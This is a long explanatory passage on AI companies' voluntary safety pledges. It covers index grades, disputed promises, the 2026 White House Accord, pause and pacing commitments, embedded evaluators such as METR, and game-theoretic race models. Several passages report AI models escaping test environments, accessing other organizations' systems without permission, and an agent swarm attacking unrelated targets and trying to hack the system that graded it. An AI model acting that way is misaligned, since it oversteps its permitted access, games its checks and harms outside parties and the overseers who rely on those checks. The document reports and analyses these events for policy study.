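The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, based on 37 indicators. The table shows each company's overall grade and its grades in the two areas closest to these pledges.

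| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | D− |

The index found that Z.ai, which had signed at Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had not published a framework more than a year after the deadline. It also urged Mistral, another Seoul signatory, to publish a full one. Among the companies with frameworks, the reviewers criticized missing numerical thresholds, a lack of truly independent audits, and uncertainty about who can stop a release. They also found that four leading companies had weakened earlier promises to pause.

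A company can also lose marks without breaking any promise, because the experts applied their own standards of good practice and chose how much weight to give each indicator. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. The index is therefore better evidence of how companies compare with one another than of how often they keep their promises.

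### Four disputed promises

Individual disputes show more clearly how a pledge fails, and what companies say when someone accuses them of breaking one.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short report about three weeks later and a fuller one after that. Google said that the first release had been experimental and that it would publish the documents when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. The dispute is largely about what counts as a release. If a company can call a widely used model experimental, it can largely choose when its duty to report begins.

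**xAI's framework.** xAI signed at Seoul and published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. But the draft applied only to future models, and xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May without a public explanation and published the final framework in August. The missed deadline was hard to dispute because xAI had set the date itself and anyone could see that the document was missing.

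**OpenAI's computing power.** In July 2023, OpenAI created a team to work on keeping AI systems much smarter than people under control. It promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and several people familiar with its work told *Fortune* that it never received anything close to 20%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to company-wide safety efforts. That is a different promise, since "safety efforts" can include much more than the team's research. Outsiders could not check the first promise, even though it gave an exact percentage, because they knew neither OpenAI's total computing power nor how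 much the team received.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and treated it as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the framework required safeguards against such a model acting against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not think this model had that ability. OpenAI had written the rule, tested the model and interpreted the rule, and the framework gave no outsider the authority to settle the disagreement.

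In the experiments, both sides usually knew exactly what a player had promised, and the experimenter recorded what the player did. Of the four cases here, only xAI's comes close to that. In the other three, the parties disagreed about what the words meant, or outsiders lacked the figures they needed to check whether the pledge was kept.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence tries to deal with the problem of checking by adding auditors. Six companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, and the heads of the other five signed for theirs. The two-page document, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", asks each company for four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding"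 accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
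4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the clause about hacking. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of models accessing other organizations' systems without permission.

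The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and acknowledged that turning the measures into law over time might make sense. But the Accord created no new legal requirements, set no penalty and, in September, gave no dates. The auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditors' findings. Rivals and the public may therefore know that an audit took place without learning its result.

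In October, a government task force set up a working group on the Accord and began planning a system for companies to report incidents. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They announced no new rules to back up the warning.

The dates came on 3 December, after the task force met the six companies (with SpaceX, xAI's new owner, in xAI's place). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

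| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to check model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have a board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

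Formal compliance with the first three is easy to check, such as whether a company has an auditor by 31 December. The rest leaves the companies more discretion, because they will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, they write their own minimum standards, and they have no deadline for finishing an audit. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls are supposed to cover.

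None of these deadlines had arrived by early December, so it was too soon to say who had kept the Accord. The July index, which did not grade Nvidia, gives a rough idea of how much the other five companies would have to change. Anthropic's framework already included a commitment to third-party audits, and OpenAI already did a good deal of external testing. The reviewers recommended that Google DeepMind and Meta set up audits, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If all six companies meet the December deadline, some will have had to change much more than others to keep the same promise.

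### Which promises companies kept more often

The individual indicators for the 2023 commitments show in the most detail what companies do after signing. The table lists some of the highest and lowest results, out of 16 companies.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join or set up a forum for sharing information | 16 |
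| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Take part in a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every type of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Give its trust and safety team real authority or resources | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |

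Companies did best on promises that required little of them or helped their business. Reporting what a model can do, for example, also advertises it. All 16 companies had joined a forum, the consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but fewer than half belonged to one that clearly shared information about risks. Labeling AI-generated images may have done well because a common labeling standard is more useful when other companies adopt it too. That makes the promise more like one in a stag hunt than one in a prisoner's dilemma.

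Part of this pattern comes from the method, since a study of public documents will find more evidence for promises that companies keep in public. But visibility does not explain all of it, because half of the companies scored zero on rewarding people who report vulnerabilities. Such a reward works only if people know about it, so a company that offers one has every reason to publicize it. Inviting outsiders to look for faults brings more work and possibly embarrassment, which may be why companies did worse on visible promises of this kind than on reporting capabilities.

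The four disputed cases fit the same pattern, but they were chosen because they caused trouble, so they cannot show how often companies break promises in general. Google and xAI were late with documents that outsiders were waiting for, but both eventually published them. To keep its promise of computing power, OpenAI would have had to divert a scarce resource from its products, and nobody outside the company could see whether it did. More than three years later, there are still no public figures that could settle the question.

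## Pledges to pause or slow AI development

A company that keeps a promise to pause or slow development could lose its competitive position to rivals that carry on, whereas testing a model or publishing a report takes some staff time and perhaps causes some embarrassment. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that four leading companies have already weakened their promises to pause or slow down. Most of the newer proposals depend on what rivals and governments do.

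### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best known of these promises in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised to pause training or withhold a model if its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to put the safeguards in place. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

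Nothing else in Anthropic's promise depended on competitors. But Anthropic defined the levels, ran the tests and could amend the policy with its board's approval. In October 2024 it added a footnote that let it lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. It said that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

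Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do. Some of the strongest safeguards moved to the industry list, so Anthropic no longer promised to adopt them alone. In exchange, it offered regular public reports on the risks from its models and a published "roadmap" of safety goals. According to *Time* magazine, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

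Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped for. One company alone might be unable to provide some of the higher-level safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state-backed hackers. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

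Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told *Time* that he found the change understandable but worrying. Under the old policy, a dangerous test result was supposed to stop development. He feared that without such a rule, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

The new conditions are also likely to go unmet when a pause would matter. If several companies are close together and all moving fast, none clearly leads, so Anthropic would have no duty to delay. Outsiders could at least ask under the 2023 promise whether a model had reached a level and whether the matching safeguards were ready, but now they have to ask what the company's leaders believe about the race and the risk.

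Anthropic's defence is partly persuasive, however. If no company could meet the highest standards alone, the old promise would have required an indefinite pause, and few people would have expected the company to carry that out. Rewriting a promise openly is also more honest than quietly breaking it. But in both cases, people who relied on the old promise no longer have it. The laboratory experiments have no real equivalent, because players could not revise a message after their partner had acted on it.

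### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI put its own exception in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It attached four conditions. Before making a change, it would

- confirm that the risks in the world had really changed
- say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements
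- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

This closely resembles Anthropic's 2024 footnote. Both assume that a second dangerous model adds little risk once a first is available. That is plausible for some kinds of misuse, since a second model that helps with biological weapons adds less risk if anyone can already get the same help from another company's model. It is much less plausible for loss of control, because each model could separately escape its developer's control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%.

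The clause also lets careful companies loosen their promises in response to one reckless company, somewhat as one player's low effort drags down the whole group in a weakest-link game. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far its standards could fall. But OpenAI itself decides whether the rival's system is high-risk, whether the safeguards are comparable and whether the adjustment is safe.

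Anthropic's 2026 condition is looser than OpenAI's in one respect. OpenAI can invoke its clause only if a rival releases something dangerous, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay, as *Time* described it, lapses if a rival catches up, even if that rival is careful.

### Asking for a way to slow down

By the summer of 2026, the debate had shifted from pausing at a danger threshold to slowing the whole field. The main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.

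In a warning published in June, Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-funded companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to "stop under the same conditions", as quoted by Fortune (2026). The company conceded that one developer could more easily pause alone, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, that would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. A meaningful agreement would also need rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who oversees it.

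OpenAI took a different position the same week. It wrote in a report, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". It wanted democratic governments to decide the rules. The two positions are closer than they seem, since neither company offered to slow down first.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, OpenAI's chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

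Their request was narrower than the title suggests. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and policy tools the world would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not commit their employers to anything.

The statement could still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Staff at each company may have worried privately about the pace, and a public list of names lets them see that rivals' staff worry too. That could help in a stag hunt. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became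 involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI gave a bleaker description of the obstacle in his comment: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

### The September essay and its three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

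He also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers by waiting. Current models show many of the faults that researchers need to study. He argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk.

By pacing, he meant slowing the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. He explicitly did not mean halting training, and he expected progress still to "seem fast". His plan had three steps:

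1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.
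3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, where they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. It did so immediately and without asking rivals to go first, though it also called on governments to require the same of other companies. It proposed the remaining steps to others. Anthropic did not promise in September to train fewer models, release them later or use less AI in its research.

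Within hours, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call. By the following Monday, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described a global slowdown as an idea that was gaining traction. But none of the three firmly committed his company to one. The players in Pittsburgh and Barcelona at least said in their messages what they intended to do, whereas someone can endorse a slowdown without saying what he will do to bring it about.

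David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Refusing to go first does not prove that a company is insincere, because even one that would much prefer joint restraint could lose by holding back alone. But a company that only wanted its rivals to slow down would make the same appeal and give the same reason for not going first, as with Farrell and Rabin's competing firms. Only an action that such a company would not take could distinguish the two, so the steps Anthropic took later are more informative than the essay.

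### What the embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic started to carry out its September commitment within about five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talking to others.

The six members of the METR team work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reported that they can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can, however, require them to remove some sensitive information.

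An earlier METR project inside the company shows how much that last power can matter. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. METR freely published its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

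That worry is reasonable, and it complicates any pacing agreement, because the companies that most need proof of Anthropic's restraint are the ones from which it most wants to hide its methods. An evaluator that rivals trust can help by reviewing the evidence and sharing only a verdict. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment for the study, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

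*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that METR also did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models during the study. And one company's openness reassures its rivals but gives that company no assurance about them. For a mutual agreement, Anthropic would need evaluators with similar access inside OpenAI, Google and the other companies. The White House Accord calls for outside auditors at all six of its signatories, but a company could meet that requirement with much less access than METR has.

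### The November essay and its five principles

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It proposed five principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The table pairs each principle with the company's closest voluntary step.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done or promised |
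|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments of the risks from models | Publishes its own risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by government agencies or organizations they license | Has outside evaluators of its own choosing |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for independent assessors | Has given METR this access |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve its successors | Will wait 14 days, as an experiment |
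| Pacing | No training or deployment past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Has delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks |

The delay moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports his estimate that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his estimate, if Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

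Unlike everything the companies said in September, the delay is an action, and if Amodei is right about the cost, a company that only wanted its rivals to slow down would not have taken it. It is a weaker signal, though, because outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it would otherwise have started in November, although METR's team may be able to check. The signal is also weaker because Anthropic used the time for work that a company might partly want to do anyway. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Investors did not seem alarmed, since the shares rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have moved them.

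Anthropic has promised that after training each model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on improving the capabilities of later models. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company called this an experiment. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

He presented it as a small first step, and it is small, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make them 25% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take 11.2 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back by less than three days. It would slow them more if the new model were a much bigger improvement, which is the case that worries Amodei most.

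Anthropic will also have to interpret some of the promise's terms by deciding which models advance the frontier, when training has ended, and which research aims at capabilities rather than safety. Embedded evaluators could watch for a breach from inside the company, and nobody else is likely to see one.

Amodei also promised, almost in passing, that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He still thought that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. The trigger is now a change in the company's beliefs, whereas in 2023 it had promised to stop when its safeguards fell behind its models.

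### Faster progress and new models

On 5 November, between the two essays, METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was moving. It judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
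|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one year at 1.9 times the old rate, or about 17 months at 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI's own help accounted for about 80% of it, but said this was very uncertain. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

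Companies also kept releasing new models. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users on 28 October and released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was available by mid-November, weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's record is mixed, because The Straits Times reports that it had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models and held back the full internal use of one.

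None of this by itself shows a broken promise. Anthropic promised in September to admit evaluators, and it did. The other companies had made no firm commitment to pace their work. Release dates are also a poor measure of speed, because one company can release several small improvements in the time another takes to make a large one.

METR's figure also has a timing problem, because it describes the period since October 2025, most of which had passed before Amodei wrote his first essay. He had cited the acceleration as his reason for wanting to slow down, so METR largely confirmed his description of the problem. Evidence about the November promises can come only later, and the clearest would be whether pretraining waited until January and whether researchers left the next frontier model alone for its first 14 days.

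A closer dispute concerns a threshold in Anthropic's own policy, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The July 2026 version sets this threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. The company must observe or expect that rate, and automation must be a plausible cause. Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) replied in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, on her reading of METR's evidence, Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

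METR had raised a similar doubt about the summer. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic was judging its own progress by a definition it had written, but outsiders had seen enough to disagree publicly, with numbers. Nobody could do that about the computing power OpenAI had promised its safety team.

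### What the critics want instead

Some critics accept that Anthropic has kept its word but object that it promised too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI needs six more generations to escape human control. He calculates that the 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. On the same assumption, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone would add about 12 to 18 months.

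Häggström's deeper objection is moral. Amodei wants longer waits but will not adopt them without guarantees that competitors will do the same. In Häggström's view, a company that might be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. He favours a policy its supporters call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

Anthropic still maintains, as it did in June, that a lone pause would mostly change who leads. Whether that is right depends on how rivals and governments would respond. If rivals continued at full speed, Anthropic would lose influence and the world would gain little time. If a dramatic stop persuaded governments to act, or gave nervous rivals an excuse to slow down too, it could achieve far more than 14 days would. No company has tried it, so both sides are guessing about the response.

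Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory assumes that rivals respond to example. In his account, recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this appealing but thinks that Anthropic's position at the front also pushes others to build more powerful AI faster, while the safety standards its example encourages are "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that leading the field speeds it up, and that a company can set an example without being in front, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz thinks that concession weakens the case for racing to stay ahead.

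## Do the laboratory results apply to AI companies?

Using these experiments to predict how AI companies will behave takes four assumptions:

1. The companies' pledges are cheap talk.
2. The companies' payoffs resemble those of a game that experimenters have studied.
3. Organisations behave roughly as student volunteers do.
4. The companies are speaking to their rivals, as players in an experiment speak to one another.

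None of the four is completely true. Competition law and the absence of Chinese developers from most of the talks are also limits that few experiments include.

### Laws that put a price on pledges

The White House commitments and the Accord set no penalties, but separate laws can penalize a company for breaking a published promise. The clearest example is California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. According to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, they also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they are following the framework. Developers still decide what to promise in their frameworks, but breaking those promises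 violates the law, and California can punish them for it.

The punishment is small. BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million. The full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

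The law also has gaps. It did not cover the incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York and Illinois now also have frontier AI laws (AEI, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*).

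The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under its AI Act, it can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A signatory that ignores its commitments under the code therefore gives regulators a reason to ask whether it is breaking the Act.

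Two older kinds of law apply to almost anything a company says in public. Consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims, and the US Federal Trade Commission has long treated a company that breaks its own privacy policy as deceiving its customers. Securities law lets investors sue over materially misleading statements. Anthropic has been more exposed to such suits since it listed its shares in November.

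Most of these laws punish false statements of fact more readily than changes of plan. "We tested this model for dangerous capabilities" is true or false when the company says it, whereas "We will pause if the risk becomes too high" is a lie only if the company never meant it, which is hard to prove. Pledges to test and report are therefore no longer pure cheap talk in California or Europe, but most pledges to slow down still are.

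### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Researchers disagree about which game the companies are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Two companies each choose whether to be careful or to race. A company that races alone gains *F* from being first, and the other loses the same amount. If at least one races, each company expects harm worth *H*, for example from an accident that ruins the whole industry.

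| | Company 2 is careful | Company 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 is careful** | 0, 0 | −*F* − *H*, *F* − *H* |
| **Company 1 races** | *F* − *H*, −*F* − *H* | −*H*, −*H* |

If company 2 races, company 1 does better by racing too, because it suffers the harm either way and avoids falling behind. If company 2 is careful, company 1 gains by racing only if the value of being first, *F*, is larger than the expected harm, *H*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *F* is larger than *H* and a stag hunt when *F* is smaller.

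In the stag hunt, the critical belief is *F*/*H*. Suppose *F* is 6. If *H* is 4, being careful isn't worthwhile even for a company that is certain its rival will be careful. If *H* is 8, the company must be at least 75% sure that its rival will be careful, and if *H* is 24, only 25% sure.

However, a greater expected harm does not remove the motive to lie. A company that means to race gains *F* if its rival believes its false promise, whatever the value of *H*. So a promise to be careful can be self-committing but not self-signalling, as in Aumann's stag hunt.

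A penalty for racing works like an increase in *H*. If a company that races expects to pay a fine of *T*, the game becomes a stag hunt once *H* + *T* exceeds *F*. If *T* alone exceeds *F*, being careful is best whatever the rival does. A $1 million fine is far too small for that if being first is worth billions.

*H* also includes only what the company expects to lose. A company can't lose more than everything it has, even if an accident would do far more harm to the rest of the world, so *H* can be too low from society's point of view. Companies may also disagree about *H*. One that thinks the danger is slight will race regardless, and a worried rival that knows this does best by racing as well.

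### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the problem. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI is safe, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

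Suppose skill also ranges from 0 to 1 and no team knows its own skill or any other team's. With two teams and full enmity, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, both choose complete safety. So the outcome depends heavily on how much more a team values its own victory than a rival's.

More information increases the risk in this model. With two teams and full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows both teams' skill levels, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

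Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, listed five things that make a company more likely to cooperate:

- more trust that others will cooperate
- a larger gain when everyone cooperates
- a smaller loss from cooperating alone
- a smaller gain from exploiting others' cooperation
- a larger loss when nobody cooperates

They argued that repeated dealings would help, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But if AI progresses in sudden leaps, or very fast, one company could get so far ahead that the race becomes more like a game played once.

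Two later papers seem to disagree about whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe hits both sides equally, so it doesn't affect either side's decision, however bad it is. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm facing a high enough risk wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

The payoff table above suggests why they differ. In the right-hand column, company 2 is already racing, so −*H* appears in both cells and makes no difference to company 1's choice. In the left-hand column, company 1 can prevent the harm by holding back, so its choice depends heavily on the size of the harm. The difference therefore depends on whether a company believes that its own restraint would change the outcome.

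*Racing to Ruin* opens with a public exchange from January 2026. Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer it. These answers fit both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma equally well, since players in both games prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. It would be more revealing to ask whether a company would keep to the pause if it could secretly carry on while the others stopped.

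The same two economists published a second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), in September. In it, each of two firms can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances steadily. If the danger from outrunning safety research is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. If the danger is moderate, both racing and pacing are equilibria. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium but all-out racing is not. Talk can help most in the middle range, where the firms need to settle on one of two stable outcomes.

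In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues get what looks like the opposite result because their teams choose a safety level only once, so a team that learns it has a close rival can only take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can match a rival's restraint. Information about rivals is more likely to help when companies can keep responding to it.

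Another group of models deals directly with pledges. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which developers may agree in pairs to follow safety precautions. A sanction slows down developers that sign and then cheat, but not those that openly refuse to sign.

In the model, if unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, private and common interests conflict when the risk of a disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, taking the risk is better for everyone, and above it, developers choose safety anyway. Commitments with sanctions reduced unsafe behaviour within the range without discouraging useful risk-taking below it. When sanctions were weak, some developers signed commitments and then broke them.

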